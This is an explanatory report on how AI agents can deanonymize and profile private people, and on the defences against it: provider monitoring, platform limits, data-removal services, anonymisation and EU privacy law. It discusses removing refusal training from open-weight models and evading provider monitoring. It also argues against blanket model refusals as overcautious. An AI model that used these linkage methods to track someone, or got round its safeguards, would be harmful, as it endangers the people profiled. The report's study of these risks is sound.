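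These were large operations that repeated the same task many times. A man who looks up his former wife once is much harder to detect, and a company that tries to catch him will also flag many innocent people. If 100 of every 100,000 searches for a person are abusive, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 abusive searches and 4,995 innocent ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Somebody at the company would then have to read thousands of private conversations to find the 90, which would itself invade people's privacy.

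Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many accounts were banned for profiling someone. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can detect deanonymization at all. Anthropic's cases suggest that they are too pessimistic about large operations but probably right about someone with a single target.

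### Open-weight models

All these controls depend on a company running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No provider sees the requests or can close the user's account. The user can also remove the refusal training, and the developer can't recall the copies.

After Claude and ChatGPT refused, Lin and colleagues used two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to profile ten consenting people, starting with only their names. Their program's claims were 81% correct, and it found 73% of the facts that the researchers knew it could have found. A human analyst did better, at 95% and 93%, but took 4.2 hours per person, compared with 1.5 for the program. The program didn't use data brokers, leaked files or private accounts, but a less scrupulous user could add all three.

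Lin and colleagues used the models through an online service, which could in principle monitor for misuse much as Anthropic does. But people can avoid monitoring by running a model themselves or choosing a service that doesn't do it. They need personal data for the model to search, so the websites that hold it can still hinder them.

### What platforms can restrict

Lermen and colleagues consider limits on data access the most effective defence in the short term. They recommend that platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. If a site let each visitor read 1,000 accounts a day, collecting the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in their LinkedIn test would take one visitor 89 days. But someone with 100 fake accounts could do it in less than a day, so a rate limit does little unless the site can also detect that one person controls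 them all.

Rate limits protect people against searches of everyone, the kind that suit blackmailers and governments, but even a strict limit does little against a determined enemy such as a former partner. A person who already suspects that "tern44" is Anna Weller needs to look at only one account, and may find the crucial post by typing her finishing time into the forum's search box. Rate limits also do nothing about copies that other people have already made. The section on American law covers whether a platform can take scrapers to court.

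Many platforms now have their own AI search tools. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large platforms with such features and found that half explicitly let their AI use what members publish. They also describe AI tools that continued to show details such as phone numbers after people had deleted the original posts. When the researchers reported the problems, some platforms didn't reply, two asked for details, and only one of those two said it intended to act. Blocking outside scrapers does little to protect members if the platform's own assistant will summarise their posts for anyone who asks.

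Default settings protect people who never open the settings page. When Facebook stopped showing likes publicly, for instance, the change covered every user at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that sites stop linking a person's profiles to one another without permission, and that they strip hidden data from uploaded files. Of 49 PDF files that one version of IcebergExplorer collected, 15 openly showed the author's name and the software used, and 7 of 49 images still contained hidden camera data, sometimes including a location.

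More private defaults also have a drawback. If Weller's forum showed posts only to established members, her secret would be safer. But people worried about their gambling often read for weeks before they dare to join, and they would no longer be able to read the posts.

Strict limits on collecting public data in bulk would hurt researchers and archives more than companies that already have the data and could keep using it. Much of the evidence on these dangers, including the Hacker News tests and the audit of CommonPool, comes from people who collected data this way, and strict limits would have made their work harder. An archive has to copy pages before anyone knows which of them will matter, so a scraping detector can't distinguish it from a scraper.

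Platforms could reduce this harm to research by giving separate access to vetted researchers who promise not to identify anyone. That would suit universities better than freelance reporters or small archives, and would let the platform decide who may study it. Rate limits do less damage than outright bans, because a researcher can usually wait 89 days for a dataset. There is still a good case for strict limits on sites where people discuss addiction, illness or abuse, because identifying someone there can do so much harm.

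### The case against broad refusal

The simplest rule would be for models to refuse every request to profile a private person, and 42% of the volunteers who had read their own dossiers wanted something close to it. But the rule would most hinder people who accept a refusal. A tenant checking a landlord would probably give up, while a stalker could switch to an open-weight model or buy a report from a people-search site.

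People who want to protect themselves would also lose a way to find out what to ask websites to delete. After IcebergExplorer profiled the 30 volunteers, 75% of them discovered information that somebody had published without their consent. Chen and colleagues helped several of them use the results to request deletion, and the websites removed both the original pages and the copies.

The rule would also hinder journalism, because models can't easily distinguish private people from public figures. Reporters using the *Epstein Files Engine* searched for all kinds of people, from bankers to assistants. A model that refused to discuss anyone without a public position would have been useless for finding people whose role in the story was still unknown.

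A model should still refuse some requests. Hussain accepts that much of what ChatGPT supplied is already available in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT helps unskilled people most by gathering this information and adapting it to their case. So a refusal can stop a jealous man with no technical skill, even if it wouldn't stop an intelligence service. It makes sense to refuse when the user has revealed a wish to frighten or track someone, or wants the current address of a person who is evidently hiding. For other requests, a model could answer the question behind the search, such as whether a landlord owns the flat, without listing his relatives and old addresses.

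### Testing models before release

Paleka and colleagues want profiling tests alongside the existing tests for hacking. Such a test could use a fixed set of questions about consenting volunteers, as the researchers did in their comparison with private investigators. It would record how many answers were right, how many were false and damaging, and how much each correct answer cost. The company would run it once with the safeguards on and once with them off, because the second result shows what people could do if the safeguards failed. Hussain suggests also comparing models with an ordinary web search to see how much they add.

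Wen and Li have already built part of this with their 822 imitation interviews, for which they know the right answers. A company could run each new model on them and see whether it names more people than the last one. But the interviews test only whether a model can identify a speaker, not whether it can uncover an affair. The results also depend on live web pages, so a model might score worse a year later only because some pages have changed or gone.

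A good test would also have to count wrong refusals. If a company measured only how often its model helped stalkers, the model could get a perfect score by refusing everyone. The test should include requests from people looking themselves up, reporters with a plausible story and tenants checking landlords.

Companies are unlikely to publish bad results about their own products unless they are forced to. Hussain wants regular independent audits, and wants regulators to consider requiring companies to assess these risks and disclose the results. OpenAI forbids both "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, so anyone who repeated Hussain's study without permission could lose their account.

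If a model scores too well on tests of this ability, restricting its use is harder than it is for hacking. Anthropic blocks some hacking requests for most people and lets security professionals apply for looser limits. A similar scheme for reporters and licensed investigators is possible, but an investigator may be working for a stalker. A company also can't easily remove the ability, because a model that is good at finding and comparing facts about a medieval bishop will also be good at finding them about a living person.

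The results could still help a company decide how closely to watch accounts and which sites to leave out of its search tool. They would matter most to a developer about to publish a model's weights, since it can't add either safeguard to copies other people already have.

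## Removing, blurring and falsifying the data

Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can ignore every AI company's safeguards, but the model still needs data to search. The people described in that data, and whoever publishes it, can try to delete it, make it vaguer or add false information. Most of these measures make a search less productive but don't prevent it.

### Deleting accounts

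Closing an old account doesn't always delete what its owner wrote. Reddit, for example, removes the username from a closed account's posts but leaves the posts up. If Anna Weller's gambling forum works the same way, closing her account would remove the name "tern44" but not the finishing time that identified her. She would have to delete or edit the post before closing the account, because she couldn't log in afterwards. Some companies also keep the data of people who leave, as Ashley Madison did.

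Someone with ten years of posts is unlikely to reread them all. Software like GraphProfiler, which traces each guessed trait to the few posts behind it, could show which to check first. An audit of the whole web can also help, as when Chen and colleagues showed 30 volunteers what their agent had found. Some began removing the links between their profiles and stopped posting on the platforms that had revealed the most.

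### Opting out of people-search sites

People-search sites are harder to deal with because the person never had an account there. She must find her page on each site and ask for its removal. Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* (August 2024) describes the obstacles. Some sites first ask for a driving licence number or a current phone number, and others require access to an email address she gave up years ago. A profile can also reappear weeks or months after a site has removed it.

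Several companies will send opt-out requests for a fee. In 2023 Consumer Reports signed up 28 volunteers from New York and California for seven such services, four per service, and opted out another four by hand. The testers had found 332 profiles of the 28 customers on 13 large people-search sites, or about 12 per person. They rechecked the pages after a week, a month and four months.

| Service | Price per year | Profiles gone within four months |
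|---|---|---|
| Optery | $249 | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 4% |
| Opting out by hand | Free | 70% |

Together the paid services removed 117 of the 332 profiles, or 35%. The cheapest service did almost as well as the most expensive. Each service had only four customers in the test, too few to show that IDX is really better than Kanary, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between removal rates of 4% and 68%. Among the sites, PeopleFinders removed 66% of the profiles and CheckPeople only 16%. Californians had 36% of their profiles removed, compared with 43% for New Yorkers, even though California law obliges data brokers to respond to opt-out requests.

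A diligent customer might get better results than the testers, who gave the services only a name, a current address and a date of birth, and didn't answer follow-up questions. But the testers never checked whether deleted profiles came back, which makes the services look better in every figure in the table. Consumer Reports has its own data-deletion app, which it disclosed and left out of the test.

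For someone hiding from a violent former partner, the share removed matters less than whether anything is left. If each of 12 profiles has a 70% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them disappear is

0.7<sup>12</sup> ≈ 1.4%

In the test, every customer of a paid service still had information on at least one site after four months. The remaining profiles may well contain the same address as the deleted ones.

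*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher average success rate, 48.2%. The researchers had 71 Americans, mostly students, each use one of four services for a month. Incogni did best, at 76.6%, and Kanary worst, at 23.4%. But these figures come from the services' own status reports, and the researchers counted a record as a success if the service had removed it or not found it. One researcher subscribed to all four services and confirmed that removals were genuine. Still, the lower figure from Consumer Reports is better evidence of what a customer gets, because its testers checked the sites directly.

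He and colleagues also asked participants whether the records the services found were about them. The 25 who checked said that 41.1% were and 30.7% were not, and they were unsure about the rest. A service can therefore report dozens of removals while the customer's own profile is still up.

Buying several subscriptions would cover more brokers, since two services' lists shared on average only about a fifth of their combined entries. But every service needs at least the customer's name, email address and city, and some reserve the right to pass on customers' data if somebody buys the company. California now runs a single platform for deletion requests, which the section on American law describes.

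### Keeping accounts apart

Opting out does not protect a pseudonymous account. The usual advice is to give it a username, picture and email address that the holder uses nowhere else, and never to link to it. This blocks the easiest way to identify the holder. Chen and colleagues point out that many people use the same distinctive nickname on several platforms, and that pages on the programming site GitHub often link to their owners' other profiles. An agent can follow such links without inferring anything.

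However, Lermen and colleagues matched many of the Hacker News accounts in their LinkedIn test even without names or links. In another test, they split Reddit users' histories in time and treated the earlier and later posts as two accounts, much as if each user had abandoned one account and started another under a new name. Language models again matched far more of these pairs than older methods did.

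People who change their name also have to change what they talk about, since the Reddit film test worked far better on users who had mentioned many films in both places. It is therefore safer to discuss a secret from an account used for nothing else. This can be lonely on a support forum, because people there get to know each other partly by talking about their children and their jobs.

### Rewriting posts

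A language model can also remove clues before anyone else sees them. Ordinary redaction software looks for names, places and numbers, so it would miss the commuter's mention of a "hook turn", which pointed to Melbourne. A model that can recognise the clue can reword the sentence to remove it.

Staab and colleagues, who had measured how much GPT-4 could infer from Reddit comments, tested this idea in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One model guesses the writer's traits and explains which words led to each guess. Another rewrites the text to remove those clues while changing as little else as possible. They repeat this for several rounds. An attacking model still made some correct guesses from the rewritten texts, but fewer than from texts processed by commercial anonymisation software. The rewriting also preserved more of the text's meaning and readability than the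 software did. In a separate study, 50 people clearly preferred the rewritten texts to the software's output, which tends to contain gaps or asterisks.

Suppose Weller's post read "Day thirty at the clinic by the sea, and I ran the local 10k in 58:14." A model might rewrite this as "A month into treatment, I finished a race I couldn't have run before." The other members would still understand that she was proud, and nobody could use her time to find her in the race results. But a rewrite can't help when the revealing detail is the point of the post. If she asked how a deputy head should tell the governors about a relapse, the question wouldn't make sense without her job.

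Rewriting has two other weaknesses. A writer who sends the original to a chatbot gives it to another company, although she could avoid this by running a model on her own computer. She also can't test the post against future attackers. A post that defeats today's models may not defeat those of 2030, and by then other people may have copies she can't edit.

### Planting false clues

A person can add false clues instead of removing true ones. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer. According to 爱范儿, the invented details included a girlfriend thanked in a research paper's acknowledgements, a different birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The changes were all reversible and not meant to attract other people's attention.

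Of the three false details, only the invented girlfriend had any effect. The agent spent about 5% more of its budget looking into her, which would be $5 on a typical $100 dossier. It also wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was practising deliberate, mild obfuscation. The false birth year and home town probably failed because other sources gave the true ones, whereas nothing online could contradict the girlfriend.

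A test with one volunteer can't show that decoys always fail. They might work better for someone with few true records online, since an agent would have less to compare them with. But the agent's remark about obfuscation could also hurt an applicant, because an employer may wonder what they are hiding. False text aimed at the software has done no better, and it almost never worked in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

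Economic theory gives a reason to expect decoys to lose value as checking gets easier. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses the fake passwords that companies leave among real ones to catch intruders. The company wants an intruder to be only just willing to try a fake, but an intruder who is that unsure also gains the most from checking first. If checking is difficult, he tries the password without checking and the decoy works. If checking is easier, the company may have to use fewer decoys among the passwords he is willing to try, so intruders can set off fewer alarms without attacking fewer real accounts.

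Unlike a fake password, a false home town doesn't set off an alarm when a stranger believes it. As with fake passwords, though, its usefulness depends on how hard it is to check, and an agent can easily compare a detail such as a birth year across ten sites.

### What publishers can leave out

A publisher can protect many people at once, including those who don't know it holds data about them. The most familiar method is redaction, which means deleting or blacking out names and other identifiers. This works fairly well on forms, where identifying details are in known places, but badly on stories, such as the scientists' accounts of their research in Anthropic's interviews. Redaction also has to be consistent, and some duplicate pages in the Epstein files were redacted differently.

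Making details less exact often protects people better than removing a few of them. If a hospital publishes years of birth instead of full dates, hardly anyone is unique, by Golle's estimates, and most researchers lose little that they need. The organisers of Weller's race could have published times to the nearest minute for everyone outside the prizes. If 400 runners finish evenly over an hour, about seven share each minute. The organisers could still have emailed every runner their exact time.

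Delaying publication protects people when the facts go out of date. If a runner uploads her route the next day, a stalker can't use it to find her during the run, though it still shows where she usually goes. An embarrassing fact may not go out of date within a lifetime. The US government waits 72 years before it opens individual census returns, but few publishers would consider waiting that long.

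Websites can also strip hidden data from uploaded files, although this doesn't remove a street sign in the background of a picture. Chen and colleagues also suggest that public announcements, such as lists of prizewinners, use initials where a full name isn't necessary. They didn't test these measures, so nobody knows how much less an agent would find.

Courts can keep their files open to readers but out of search engines. CanLII, Canada's main free library of judgments, asks search engines not to index its decisions, so that a neighbour who types a name into Google won't come across a divorce. This works only if other sites that publish the judgments do the same. A Romanian website, Globe24h, copied Canadian judgments, let search engines index them and charged people for quick removal, until a Canadian court ruled against it in 2017.

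This kind of obscurity is also weaker against an agent, which can use a court's own search page as easily as Google. Small fees won't stop an agent either, since a 30-page bankruptcy filing costs $3 at the American federal courts' price of 10 cents a page. Limiting automated searches would probably do more, but it would also hinder reporters who study thousands of cases to see how courts treat them. In Europe, people can ask search engines to delist results, which the next section covers.

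### k-anonymity

A publisher can make a more exact promise when the data is a table of records. In the late 1990s, the computer scientists Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed *k*-anonymity. A table is *k*-anonymous if at least *k* records share every combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it. Publishers usually achieve this by replacing exact values with ranges.

Suppose Weller's clinic publishes the following table for researchers. The clinic has replaced ages with ten-year bands and cut postcodes to their first two digits.

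| Row | Age | Postcode | Reason for stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | 41\*\* | Alcohol |
| 2 | 30–39 | 41\*\* | Depression |
| 3 | 40–49 | 43\*\* | Gambling |
| 4 | 40–49 | 43\*\* | Gambling |
| 5 | 40–49 | 43\*\* | Gambling |

The smallest group has two rows, so the table is 2-anonymous. A neighbour who knows that a 35-year-old from the first area stayed at the clinic can't tell whether her row is 1 or 2, or why she went. But suppose Weller is 44 and lives in the second area. A governor of her school who knows that she was a patient can find out why she went without knowing which of the last three rows is hers, because all three give the same reason.

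The clinic could merge all five rows into one group, aged 30 to 49, with postcodes beginning with 4. The table would then be 5-anonymous, and the governor could conclude only that Weller had a 60% chance of having been treated for gambling. That is still grounds for strong suspicion, and researchers could no longer compare the two age groups. A stricter rule, *l*-diversity, requires each group to contain at least *l* different sensitive values. The original table would fail this rule if *l* were 2. But a group with one patient treated for gambling and one for alcohol would pass, and a deputy head may not want the school to learn that she was treated for one or the other.

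k-anonymity also assumes that the publisher knows which details an outsider could already have. This is reasonable for age and postcode, but not for film ratings. Making every Netflix subscriber's history match several others would have destroyed most of what the contest needed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids having to guess what outsiders know. It applies to the procedure that produces a result rather than to the table. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

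Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The rule applies in both directions, so including one person in the data can't make any result much more or much less likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit on this change. Suppose an outsider knows every other record in the clinic's files and thinks there is a 50% chance that Weller's is there too. The table gives the most that a published result could raise that probability.

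| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest possible belief that she is in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

The clinic adds a random number to its count of people treated for gambling before publishing the result. One patient changes the count by at most one, so the random error need only be about one patient on average at ε = 1, and about ten at ε = 0.1. If the clinic has treated 1,200 people, neither error matters to a researcher. If it has treated three, an error of ten makes the figure useless. This is intended, because an accurate count of three would reveal a lot about each patient.

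Each additional statistic weakens the protection. Ten counts at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1, and an outsider who could ask the same question without limit could average the errors away. Publishers who want many accurate figures therefore need a large total ε. The US Census Bureau used a slightly looser form of differential privacy for its 2020 redistricting figures, with a total ε of 19.61. Since e<sup>19.61</sup> is more than 300 million, the guarantee by itself rules out almost nothing. It describes the worst case, and a real attacker would probably learn far less, but readers can't tell how strong a differential privacy guarantee is unless the publisher also gives ε.

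Differential privacy can't protect a post that people are supposed to read. The definition requires the result to be almost as likely if the person had never taken part, but without Weller the forum would practically never contain her post about the clinic and the race. Enough random changes to satisfy the definition would leave nothing of what she wrote. A count can still be useful after such changes because it depends only slightly on any one person.

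Differential privacy also doesn't stop inferences from general patterns. A differentially private survey could show a pattern like the invented link between an energy drink and gambling while revealing very little about any one participant. Anyone could then apply the finding to Weller, whether or not she had answered the survey. Kosinski and colleagues' formula for Facebook likes would also work about as well if they had calculated it with differential privacy, since no single volunteer affects it much.

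### Copies, relatives and deductions

A person can only ask for the removal of copies she knows about. The volunteers who had both the original pages and their copies taken down worked from a list supplied by Chen and colleagues. Even such a list can't include files on somebody's own computer or in a broker's archive.

Other people's posts are a separate problem. Antipov reports that the surprising findings in the dossiers by Paleka and colleagues came partly from old posts and from what volunteers' relatives and acquaintances had put online. All 30 volunteers in the earlier study said the information about them was out of their control. They may have been slightly too pessimistic, since Weller could ask her sister to delete the caption, which would cost less than any removal service. But she would have to know that the caption mattered, and the race organisers and the land registry have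 less reason to agree to such a request.

Removing one trace can still make a large difference. If Weller deletes the forum post before anyone copies it, the other four traces show that she was away for seven weeks and sold her house, but not why. A hostile reader might guess illness, divorce or a prison sentence, but couldn't support any of these guesses.

Other deductions don't depend on one post. The volunteer whose email domain revealed a home address could hardly have known to delete it. Chen and colleagues describe another volunteer who had a public account about hobbies. Its posts were tagged at cafés near work in one city during the week and at places in another city at weekends, and some were about meals at expensive restaurants. The agent used these posts to work out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed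 all of it and was shocked, because no single post contained any of these facts.

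## Legal limits in Europe and China

Anna Weller's race organisers can refuse to round her finishing time, and a data broker can ignore her letters, unless her requests have some legal force. The main law in the European Union (EU) is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply it, and Britain kept a close copy after leaving the EU.

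Suppose Weller lives in the EU and applies to become head of another school. The school pays a background-check company €100 for a dossier on her. The company's AI agent finds the five traces, links them and reports that she probably spent early 2019 in treatment for a gambling addiction.

### Public facts are still personal data

The GDPR protects any information about an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is public. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reached the same conclusion in 2008 under an earlier law, in a case about Finnish tax records that anyone may inspect. The company therefore needs a legal basis for using Weller's race result, just as it does for the forum post.

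Weller hasn't consented to the dossier, the company has no contract with her, and no law obliges it to investigate her. In practice, that leaves "legitimate interests" as the legal basis. The company can rely on it only if the company or its customer has a lawful interest and needs the data to pursue it, and if Weller's interests don't outweigh that interest. The school has good reason to care who will run its budget, but it could ask for references instead of going through her sister's photographs, so it has little need for most of the dossier.

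Weighing the two sides includes asking what Weller could reasonably expect, which is close to Nissenbaum's test of whether a flow of information fits the setting it came from. In 2017 guidance on data at work, EU regulators warned employers not to assume that they may use a candidate's social media profile just because it is public. The company's reliance on public sources still helps its case, because the Court of Justice said in 2011 that using data from non-public sources is a more serious intrusion.

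Keeping old records can also become unlawful. When a German court releases someone from their debts, the public insolvency register posts a notice and deletes it after six months. The credit bureau SCHUFA copied these notices and kept them for three years. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a private company may not keep them longer than the public register does.

The company must also tell Weller about the dossier and where its data came from. A company that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned has to inform that person within a month, or when it first passes the data on (here, when the school gets its report) if that is sooner. Weller would then learn that her sister's album was a source, which she could hardly have guessed.

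People often object once they know a company holds their data. A company in Poland had copied data on about six million people from public business registers, but told only the 90,000 or so whose email addresses it had. More than 12,000 of them objected. At that rate, about 800,000 of the six million would have objected. The company argued that writing to the others by post would cost too much, but the Polish regulator fined it about €220,000 in 2019. The GDPR excuses companies from telling people when this would take a disproportionate effort, but a company that has just sold a report on one woman would struggle to claim this exception if the report includes her address.

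Weller can demand a copy of the dossier, object to it, and have the company erase whatever it holds unlawfully. She can also sue for compensation if she can show actual harm, which needn't be serious. The Court held this in 2023, in the case of an Austrian who was upset that the postal service had used statistics to guess which party he favoured. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, if the company breaks the law by not telling Weller about the dossier, she is unlikely ever to complain.

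### When the searcher is a private person

Weller's former husband could run the same search at home. The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so people don't need a legal basis to keep an address book. The exemption probably covers him if he reads the dossier and doesn't show it to anyone.

The Court interprets this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it denied the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page, mentioning that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. Its reason was that anyone on the internet could read the page. The Court also denied the exemption to a Czech homeowner in 2014, because his security camera also filmed the street, and to Jehovah's Witnesses who kept notes on the people they visited in 2018, because preaching is directed at outsiders. By this reasoning, the husband would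 lose the exemption if he posted the dossier online, and probably also if he sent it to the school.

The law is weakest against someone who only wants an address, because that person doesn't need to publish anything. Laws against stalking and harassment may apply, but often only after the person has started to use what they found. The GDPR still applies to companies that provide tools for personal searches, so a people-search site can't rely on its customer's exemption for personal use. It is less clear how much responsibility an AI company has for a search that a user requested.

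### Health, sex life and belief

Special category data includes health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and trade union membership. The GDPR bans its use unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. So the background-check company can weigh its interests against Weller's when it reports that she sold her house, but to report an addiction it would need her explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for legal claims. A service like Whitebridge AI, which looks for religious and political content, would need an exception for everyone it reports on. Criminal convictions fall under a separate rule, which generally requires official control or a specific law.

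The company might reply that it found no medical record and only drew a conclusion. Three rulings make this a poor defence.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law (case C-184/20). The law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare certain private interests, and an official website published the declarations, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't special category data, but readers can often deduce from it whether someone is gay. The Court held that publishing details that indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as using data on sexual orientation.

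Case C-252/21, from 2023, concerned Meta's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that the ban covers such data if it reveals something sensitive, even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

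Case C-21/23, decided in 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the customers' orders as health data because the medicines were probably for the people who ordered them, even though some customers may have been buying for someone else.

The company's claim about Weller is therefore health data even if another runner finished in 58:14 and wrote the post. The law protects her equally from false and true inferences, and the company can't use its agent's frequent errors as a defense.

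Taken literally, these rulings could cover almost any data. Liking Britney Spears on Facebook was a weak hint that a man was gay, but few people would want to treat every list of her fans as data on sexual orientation. The Court has not said exactly how weak a hint can be and still count. A dossier that explicitly states the conclusion is clearly covered, wherever the limit lies.

### What "manifestly made public" allows

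One of the exceptions covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court held that visiting a website doesn't make data about the visit public in this sense. Clicking a "like" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people.

Case C-446/21, also from 2024, involved Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court accepted that he might have made that fact manifestly public, but held that this did not allow Meta to collect other data about his sexual orientation from outside its platform and use it to choose his advertisements.

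The forum where "tern44" wrote was open to anyone with an email address, so the company could argue that Weller had made her treatment public. But she disclosed it only as "tern44" and never connected that name with her own. The ruling suggests that even if she had spoken about her treatment under her own name at a conference, the company could not treat the speech as permission to search for signs of a relapse. It would still need an ordinary legal basis to quote the speech. Her sister's caption doesn't qualify for the exception, because Weller did not publish it.

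### Google Spain and delisting

In 2010 a Spanish man complained that a Google search for his name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998. They announced an auction of property to recover his social security debts, a matter settled years earlier. Spain's regulator let the newspaper keep the notices, because a ministry had ordered their publication, but told Google to stop showing them in searches for his name. Google challenged the order.

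In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is itself responsible for the personal data in its results. The court reasoned that a search by name gives anyone an overview of a person's life, made of details that otherwise "could not have been interconnected or could have been only with great difficulty". This reasoning is very close to the ideas of aggregation and practical obscurity. People can therefore ask a search engine to leave pages out of the results for their name (delisting) if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The search engine can refuse if the public has a stronger interest in finding the page, for instance because the person holds public office.

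Two rulings in 2019 clarified search engines' duties. If a page contains special category data, the search engine must delist it on request unless keeping it listed is strictly necessary to inform the public. If results about an old criminal case stay up, the search engine must put the current legal position first, such as an acquittal before an arrest. EU law requires delisting across the EU but not worldwide. In 2022 the Court added that a search engine must delist a page if the person supplies evidence that an important part of it is plainly false, even if they haven't sued the publisher.

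Newspapers sometimes have to change their own pages. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU, accepted a Belgian order that the newspaper *Le Soir* remove a driver's name from an online archive article about a fatal crash in 1994. The driver had served his sentence and been legally rehabilitated. Removing his name protects him better than having search engines delist the article, because a delisted article can still appear in searches that don't use his name.

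When a result is removed only from searches for a person's name, an AI agent can still find the page using other search terms. A neighbour who searches for the name of the Spanish man in *Google Spain* won't see the auction, and has no reason to search for "property auction 1998". An agent that is looking for money trouble and knows where he lived might try those words or use the newspaper's own search page. The reasoning in *Google Spain* seems to fit a chatbot's report on a named person at least as well as a list of links, but removing the result from one company's product doesn't remove the page from the web.

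### Journalism

The GDPR requires each country to make exceptions for journalism, and for academic, artistic and literary work, where needed to protect free expression. In the Finnish tax case, one company printed the incomes of 1.2 million people, and a related company sold the same information by text message to anyone who sent in a name. The Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that journalism can include anything done solely to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, even for profit and by people who don't work for the media. But the Finnish courts decided that the journalism exception didn't cover publishing raw records on this scale, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted their ban in 2017.

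By this standard, a reporter who reveals that a finance minister hid gambling debts has strong protection, while a website that sells records of everyone's debts has little. A story about Weller would fall somewhere in between. Her treatment might matter if money had disappeared from the school, but otherwise readers seem to have no need to know about it.

National laws differ widely. In Sweden, people-search sites can obtain a publishing certificate that gives them constitutional protection designed for the press. These sites publish home addresses and birthdays, and one service sells access to criminal judgments. In 2024 a Swedish court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law permits such protection for that kind of service. Until then, Swedes had found it hard to use the GDPR against these sites, even though it applies in Sweden as it does in Germany.

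### Clearview AI and the ban on scraping faces

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs without asking the people in them. European regulators found that it had no legal basis for this and that it was using biometric data, which is special category data when used to identify someone.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
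| France, for ignoring the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

These penalties total €95.7 million, but Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. The company has no office in the EU and argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. A European regulator can't seize money in New York, and American courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments. Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, but a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025.

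Regulators have therefore looked for other people to hold responsible. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether Clearview's directors were personally liable, and warned Dutch organisations that using the service was illegal. In October 2025 noyb, the Austrian privacy group that Schrems founded, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could make it harder for the managers to travel to Europe.

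Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act also bans systems that use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their sexual orientation, religion or political opinions, which would cover a commercial version of Wang and Kosinski's program. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 members approved a simplification of the law that keeps its main provisions.

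The ban covers only "untargeted" collection, so it doesn't apply to an agent that gathers only pictures of Weller. The GDPR still applies if a company runs the agent. The AI Act also doesn't solve the problem of collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

### The fine over Grindr's advertising data

Regulators can more easily act against advertising companies that have a presence in Europe. On 2 October 2026, Norway's regulator fined Xandr, now owned by Microsoft, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million). Xandr had helped run automatic auctions for advertising space in the gay dating app Grindr.

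*Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board, on which national regulators sit, explains the reasoning behind the fine. Xandr handled at least people's advertising identifiers, their IP addresses and the fact that they were using Grindr. The Norwegian regulator treated use of the app as data about sexual orientation, so Xandr needed explicit consent. Xandr had relied on consent that Grindr collected, but that consent was invalid. The regulator held that each company must check for itself that consent is valid and covers what it does with the data.

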